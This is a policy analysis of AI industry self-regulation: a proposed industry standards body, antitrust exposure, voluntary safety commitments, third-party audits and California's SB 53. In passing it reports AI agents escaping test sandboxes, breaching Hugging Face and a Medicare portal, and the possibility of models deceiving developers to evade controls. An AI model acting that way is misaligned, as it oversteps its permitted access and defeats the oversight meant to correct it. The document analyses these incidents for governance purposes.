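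Open-weight models also need different tests. People who download one can remove its safeguards, so a fair evaluation should measure what the model can do without them. A body run by developers of closed models would readily accept this test, because it makes their rivals' models look more dangerous. The body should therefore publish its reasoning and results.

The last open question is who should do the testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources and want to add tests, while others are undecided about whether the Standards Authority should do any testing. Two testers could catch more faults, but a company could publicise whichever result it preferred. The testers could prevent this by agreeing in advance to publish both results for every model, leaving out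 details that would help an attacker.

李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that doubt by explaining what the Standards Authority will do that the forum can't.

### Advice the plan has yet to follow

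In July 2026, when federal oversight still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* set out five questions for such a body. Three of the issues it raised have become harder to settle since the companies decided to go ahead without the government.

One challenge is keeping the body independent of the companies it oversees. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged trust in the ratings. AI developers that fund their own evaluators would have a similar relationship with them. Having a majority of public governors helps FINRA stay independent, but people worry that such governors can develop their own conflicts of interest and move away from public priorities. The Standards Authority would need to keep checking its governors' interests after appointing them.

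An industry body would also struggle to guarantee testers access to AI systems. Companies now give testers access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse. A federal law could have guaranteed access, but a private body can only require it in a membership contract, which a company can leave. A notice period would reduce this problem. A member that had to give a year's notice, for example, couldn't resign the week before a release it expected to fail the tests.

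An industry body also has trouble gaining legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations expected allied governments to hesitate before accepting standards from an industry-funded American body, and the public to distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The reported remit covers only safety and security. That makes it easier to carry out, but the founders shouldn't then claim that a model meeting the body's standards is good for society.

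Security and measurement would be difficult for any tester. A body with early access to every frontier model would attract spies, and some of its findings could be national secrets. Researchers have not settled how to measure frontier models, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer updates the system.

The first piece of advice was to separate writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools, and carrying out evaluations. Industry could pay for the tools, but no money from AI companies should go to writing the specifications. Writing is cheap compared with testing, so if the whole operation cost $200 million a year and the specifications took $10 million of it, foundations or governments would need to provide only 5% of the budget. This wouldn't remove every bias, since many of the best-qualified writers have worked for a developer or hope to, but no company could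 threaten to withdraw the writers' funding over a rule it disliked. By contrast, the plan, as reported, puts rule-writing and perhaps testing in a single body that the companies create.

### Speed, expertise and capture

The best arguments for letting industry write the rules are speed and knowledge. Hassabis wanted tests revised every quarter, which would mean twelve revisions in the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for producing one standard. Developers' staff also know which safeguards have failed recently. A legislature would have to wait for someone to tell it, and might then write a rule that was obsolete by the time it took effect.

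These advantages are greatest for technical details. A scale for rating jailbreaks needs to be written by people who have seen many of them, and a mistake in it is easy to correct. Developers could write such tests while a public body set the level a model has to reach, since that level depends on how much risk people will accept.

Even when an industry body follows its own procedures, it can be captured, meaning that the companies its rules are meant to bind control how those rules are made. In 1980 a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic pipes in its model code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. Steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme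 Court ruled that the steel maker was not immune from liability. The vote would have been harder to pack if it had been limited to experts instead of open to anybody who paid to register.

Rules can also become barriers to entry. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to AFP. Gomez said everyone agreed that AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was over who wrote them and whose interests they protected. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most start-ups, but a growing company would face all the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The body could give such a company a free first review on a guaranteed date, so that waiting for testing didn't delay it more than the body's founders.

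Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised leaving regulation to the labs. Even a well-designed industry body is open to the objection that voters didn't choose it. It can still be worth having while legislators can't agree, as long as it doesn't become a reason for them to stop trying.

### Which joint rules are lawful

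In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, without considering possible benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the gains. The table gives a rough idea of how risky different joint rules would be for AI developers.

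| What the companies agree to do | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Measure dangerous capabilities in the same way | Low, if outsiders can use the method too |
| Warn one another about jailbreaks | Low, if the information stays within safety teams |
| Pass an independent test before release | Moderate: it may delay products, so the test must be fair and no stricter than safety requires |
| Refuse to deal with companies that don't join | High, especially if the members are the market leaders |
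| Tell one another about future prices or release dates | High |
| Slow down development or cap how capable models become | Highest, because it limits what customers can buy |

An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said Congress should decide that question. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

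Sharing data among competitors can also lead to antitrust accusations. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats of helping meat processors raise prices and reduce output by collecting their data and circulating it among them. American Action Forum cites the case in calling for clearer guidance. A body that collects incident reports should therefore remove details of costs, customers and future products before sharing the reports.

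European law also complicates enforcement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can normally agree on a standard if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to follow it. A body with compulsory rules wouldn't meet the last condition. It wouldn't necessarily break the law, but it would have to show that the benefits justified the restriction.

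FINRA faces less risk under competition law because the SEC supervises its rules, and US courts have held that securities law takes priority where the two clearly conflict. Federal oversight would have given the AI body a source of enforcement and a better chance of similar protection, but the White House plan stalled.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The risk became real on 18 September 2026, when four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, in a proposed nationwide class action. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They point to an essay Amodei published on 12 September urging industry-wide cooperation, and to Altman,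 Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreeing the same day. They also cite a July statement by senior employees about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. But a rule in the Standards Authority's rulebook would be a written agreement, so the companies couldn't argue that they had never agreed.

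Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in the essay suggested that the government mediate the talks or at least enable them, and asked for a narrow waiver from competition law. Huamani reports that Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

People disagree about how much cooperation competition law prevents. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who won't let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security, because the rules are unclear. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm is invisible, because companies narrow or abandon projects before anyone could challenge them. Such harm is hard to measure, and a company can blame competition law when it refuses to do something it didn't want to do anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged sensitive information under legal safeguards since 2025, so the law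 clearly allows some cooperation.

Guidance would help companies find out how much they can cooperate without breaking antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and asked for ideas for new ones in February 2026. *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), criticises the lack of a replacement and calls for "safe harbours", meaning descriptions of safety work that the agencies promise not to challenge. Lawfare suggests that Congress could instead copy the antitrust exemption that already covers sharing information about cyber threats.

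Restoring the old text wouldn't solve the problem, because its main safe harbour covered only collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, and the leading AI developers would probably exceed that. A new safe harbour would have to depend on what the companies share and agree, not on their size.

Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also asked for safe harbours to return. A formal exemption passed by Congress would go further than guidance, but it could protect a disguised deal to hold back rivals as easily as a real safety rule, and Congress might be slow to repeal it.

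Companies can learn from guidance what the agencies will do, but their customers can still sue. The four subscribers could have brought the same case under the old guidelines. Until Congress acts, the Standards Authority would be safest sticking to common tests, incident definitions and auditor qualifications, which make up most of its reported remit. Hassabis also suggested that such a body might coordinate a slowdown, but a private body would be taking a serious legal risk if it tried that without the government.

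## Obtaining commitments and checking that they are kept

While the Standards Authority remains a plan, outsiders mostly have to rely on AI companies' public promises. They can check a promise if it states who will do what by when, what evidence that party will provide, and what happens if it fails.

Many promises about AI answer only one or two of these. In 2023, for example, leading companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who look for harmful uses of a product. The table shows how a company could rewrite this pledge.

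| Question | The 2023 pledge | A version outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | "Companies" | The chief executive |
| What will they do? | "Empower" the team | Give the head of trust and safety written authority to postpone any model release by up to 30 days |
| By when? | No date | 31 March 2027 |
| What is the evidence? | None | The company publishes the written authority and, every six months, a list of the releases postponed and for how long |
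| What if they fail? | Nothing | The company loses a $30 million deposit, held by an independent trustee, if it releases a postponed model early or doesn't publish the list |

The new version is narrower than the old one because it leaves out other ways to empower a team, such as hiring more people. A head of trust and safety who fears losing the job may also never postpone anything. But the published list would show that nothing had been postponed, and two people reading the same records would agree on whether the company had kept its promise.

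Better evidence also allows a smaller penalty to deter a breach. If a company would gain $20 million by breaking its promise, the deposit it forfeits if caught has to exceed $200 million when outsiders detect one breach in ten, but only $25 million when published records let them detect eight in ten.

In the United States, a broken promise can have legal consequences even without a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But the agency would have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead someone, so vague wording protects the company here too.

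### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have staff and outside testers attack their models to find faults, to protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, to report what their models can and can't do, and to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

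The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. It therefore did not apply to a new model that fell just short of GPT-4. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

The White House did not set up any way to monitor the commitments. Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the checking themselves:

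1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an exact excerpt from the text.
2. They collected what the 16 companies had published about their own conduct up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
3. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 pairs of scores. A company got a point only if its own documents supported it.
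4. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
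|---|---|
| Report their models' capabilities | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
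| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep or good for sales. Describing a model's capabilities also advertises it, and every company could join a forum by joining a government-run consortium. But fewer than half of them could show that any forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 companies on zero and none with full marks, the average could not exceed 20.8%.) The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewards to outsiders who report faults. That low score is harder to excuse, because a company gains nothing by keeping a reward secret from the people it hopes to attract.

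A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Some companies did little model development, so the promise barely applied to them.

The method could also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The commitment on marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no images or sound passed automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something else that contradicted them. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because of a partnership with two child protection organisations, although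 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for other companies. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write documents and more reason to publish them. The study also can't show what any company would have done if it had never signed. Its most practical recommendation, which would partly fix this, is that each company publish, six months after making a commitment, what it did to fulfil each part and what it changed as a result.

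### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because one of them had a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The signatories also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model.

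*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight were all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) and five from other countries.

The deadline seems to have worked on the companies that took it seriously. More than half of the twelve published frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several appeared within days of the Paris summit. METR had already counted twelve by March 2025, so the remaining companies apparently felt little pressure once the deadline had passed without consequences. xAI, one of the twelve, published a draft for the summit and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took about six.

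The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder to check than the promise to publish, because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework later. Anthropic, for example, changed its pause commitment in February 2026.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. They concluded that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept them.

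The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that many frameworks don't explicitly connect a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could cause. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their broader safety practices, and none received more than a C+.

Reviewers who borrow their criteria from aviation may expect more precision than anyone can yet justify for AI, because researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. Despite that disagreement, a company can state who will decide, by when, and where it will publish the decision.

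### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea there with the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, who was sitting next to him. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the chief executives met Trump for lunch the following week.

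Six company leaders signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
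2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Three of them, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing, which explains the wording about hacking in the first commitment.

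The text had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". But none of the four commitments lets companies inspect each other, as American nuclear operators do through INPO, or even see each other's audits.

The accord may also have asked for little that was new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, such as internal controls. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The second commitment would be valuable if it gave internal teams the power to stop such a model. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised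 concerns about model security months before the breach and that the company ignored them.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both had made the 2023 commitments, on which Microsoft scored 73.3% and Amazon 66.7%, well above Nvidia's 50%. xAI had never made them. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which companies are more careful. Their absence from the list also leaves a gap in coverage, since Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and rent other developers' models to many businesses.

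### The deadlines of 3 December

The government set up a task force to follow up. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and the control of models.

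On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced the accord's first dates. SpaceX now represents xAI. The table combines the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with the official wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The last two columns assess how much each step would prove.

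| Deadline | Commitment | Could a company meet it on paper only? | Evidence that would show more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Yes, by giving an existing team a new name | The team's size, its leader, and its power to stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Mostly: a signed contract is enough | The audit's scope, the auditor's access and a completion date |
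| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes, since the commitment is to produce a document | A test for each control, and a date for passing it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Yes, because each company can write its own minimum | Results showing how often the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Yes, even if the committee never meets | A published summary of what the committee found and ordered |

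These dates are still an improvement. On 1 January, reporters can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and any company without one will visibly have missed the deadline. Hiring an auditor is also the hardest step to take in name only, because it gives someone outside the company a reason to ask for records. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Twenty-eight days was also a short time in which to hire an auditor. A thorough audit would require a company to agree on the scope, check the auditor for conflicts of interest and arrange secure access, but a company that wanted only to meet the deadline could sign a short contract and leave those steps for later. The task force could identify such companies by asking for the scope and end dates of their contracts.

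### What makes an audit worth having

Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to catch only half of its agents' attempts to break out of a test environment, and the monitor catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. An audit therefore needs criteria from outside the company, such as a standard or a test that several companies share. According to Deutscher, a start-up called AIUC has released a framework for AI safety audits, written with input from AI companies and executives at large businesses. The accord doesn't require auditors to use this or any other framework.

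An auditor also needs enough access to answer the question. Someone who can only prompt a finished model can find out whether it gives dangerous advice, but not whether the company noticed when an agent misbehaved during training, because the alarms and logs are inside the company. To check that, an auditor would have to read the logs, interview staff and plant some violations to see whether the monitors catch them. The "employee-like" access that Anthropic promised evaluators should be enough for this. The auditor's contract should also let it disclose any access the company refused and any findings it removed, as METR's agreement with Anthropic did for redactions.

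An outside auditor may not be independent if it also sells consulting to the developer, because it may go easy on the developer to protect the larger contract. US law therefore stops accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. AI has few qualified auditors, and many have worked for a developer, so a strict ban on past ties might leave nobody to do the work. Publishing these ties and banning auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit would be a reasonable start. The planned Standards Authority has not yet solved the separate problem of who should accredit auditors.

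The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to choose and pay outside auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy.

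Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than the safety of an AI model. But the six signatories could copy the design by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.

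Finally, an audit has to have consequences. Under the accord, a bad finding goes to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. No one has to tell the public or the government. Financial auditors in the United States work under a stricter rule. If an auditor reports to the board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission, whether or not it resigns.

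An AI developer could write a similar rule into its audit contract today. Ordinary faults would stay private while the company fixed them, but if a serious one remained after, say, 30 days, the auditor would tell the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies may object that this gives staff a reason to hide problems from auditors. The grace period reduces that risk, because the auditor would not report a fault to the government if the company disclosed it early and fixed it in time.

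### When a promise becomes law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, attaches deadlines and penalties to promises that developers had previously made voluntarily, and adds some duties that no voluntary scheme had. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who work on such risks if they report a serious danger. Protecting these employees may matter most for checking promises, because employees often know about a breach long before any outsider could.

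However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report would probably have depended on whether the agent's behaviour met the test for deception.

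The Carnegie report on SB 53's first year, by Ziosi and colleagues, treats the law as a first step. It says California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks must be. It can't enforce the fine for breaking a framework as vague as those Stelling and colleagues reviewed, because no one could show that a company had broken it.

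The report also shows how few people work in this field. By the time it came out, one member of its writing group had moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and auditors should disclose such moves too.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the voluntary accord goes further than the law here. But even a legal duty to have an audit doesn't guarantee one. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may have broken the law, or they may have decided that it didn't cover their tools. Employers can decide this without telling anyone, so the researchers couldn't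 tell which had happened. A better law would require employers to publish any claim that they are exempt.

New York State and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to Ziosi and colleagues, who expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. By November it was planning tougher rules for AI, as *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). SB 53 would not have helped much even if it had covered the breach, since the report would have gone to an office in California. A duty to notify the government of the affected country within a few days would have addressed the three-month delay.

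In December 2026, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing, which went further than the accord it had declined to sign. Such a rule would remove the lone adopter's disadvantage, because every competitor would face the same delay. It would also suit Microsoft's business, since Microsoft sells other developers' models and benefits when someone else checks them, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. Capacity is the harder problem, because a compulsory test would let a small government tester hold up every release. The government would have to pay for enough staff to avoid a queue.

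### Do promises bring laws closer or delay them?

People who think that voluntary promises prepare the way for law can point to SB 53. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, other companies copied the idea, and the Seoul commitments spread it further. Two years after the first framework, California made such frameworks compulsory. Legislators could see that companies were able to write them, so it was harder to argue that the duty was impossible. The White House accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

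Others think the promises take the place of law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed any, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is no longer in force. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. It is also awkward that the company leader who drafted the accord first discussed it with the Speaker of the House, who has great influence over whether a federal bill gets a vote.

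Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach are already trying to impose liability. They allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law and that the agent's autonomy is no defence.

Some supporters of self-regulation want it to replace law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation appeals mainly because companies can revise a voluntary practice faster than legislators can amend a law.

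In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to an average of 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU monitored their progress and warned that it would legislate if they failed. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a law requiring an average of 130 grams by 2015. The industry reached that figure two years early in laboratory tests, but cars emitted considerably more on the road.

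The promise probably delayed the law by several years. But it set a numerical target and a deadline, so nobody could dispute that the industry had missed it, and the EU already had a monitoring system when it legislated. The 2023 White House commitments had no numerical targets or deadlines, so companies could fall short for years without anyone having to admit it.

Voluntary practice may affect how strict a law is as well as when it passes. Building on existing practice helped California's bill pass but also limited how much it changed. If the six signatories adopt weak internal standards in January 2027, legislators who later copy those standards will make them the legal minimum.

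The task force could reduce both dangers before its 120 days end. The accord's last deadline is 31 January, about 12 days earlier, which leaves time to publish which companies met each deadline and on what evidence. The task force could also announce beforehand that it will recommend a law on any commitment that a signatory misses, which would give companies that prefer to avoid legislation a reason to keep their promises.
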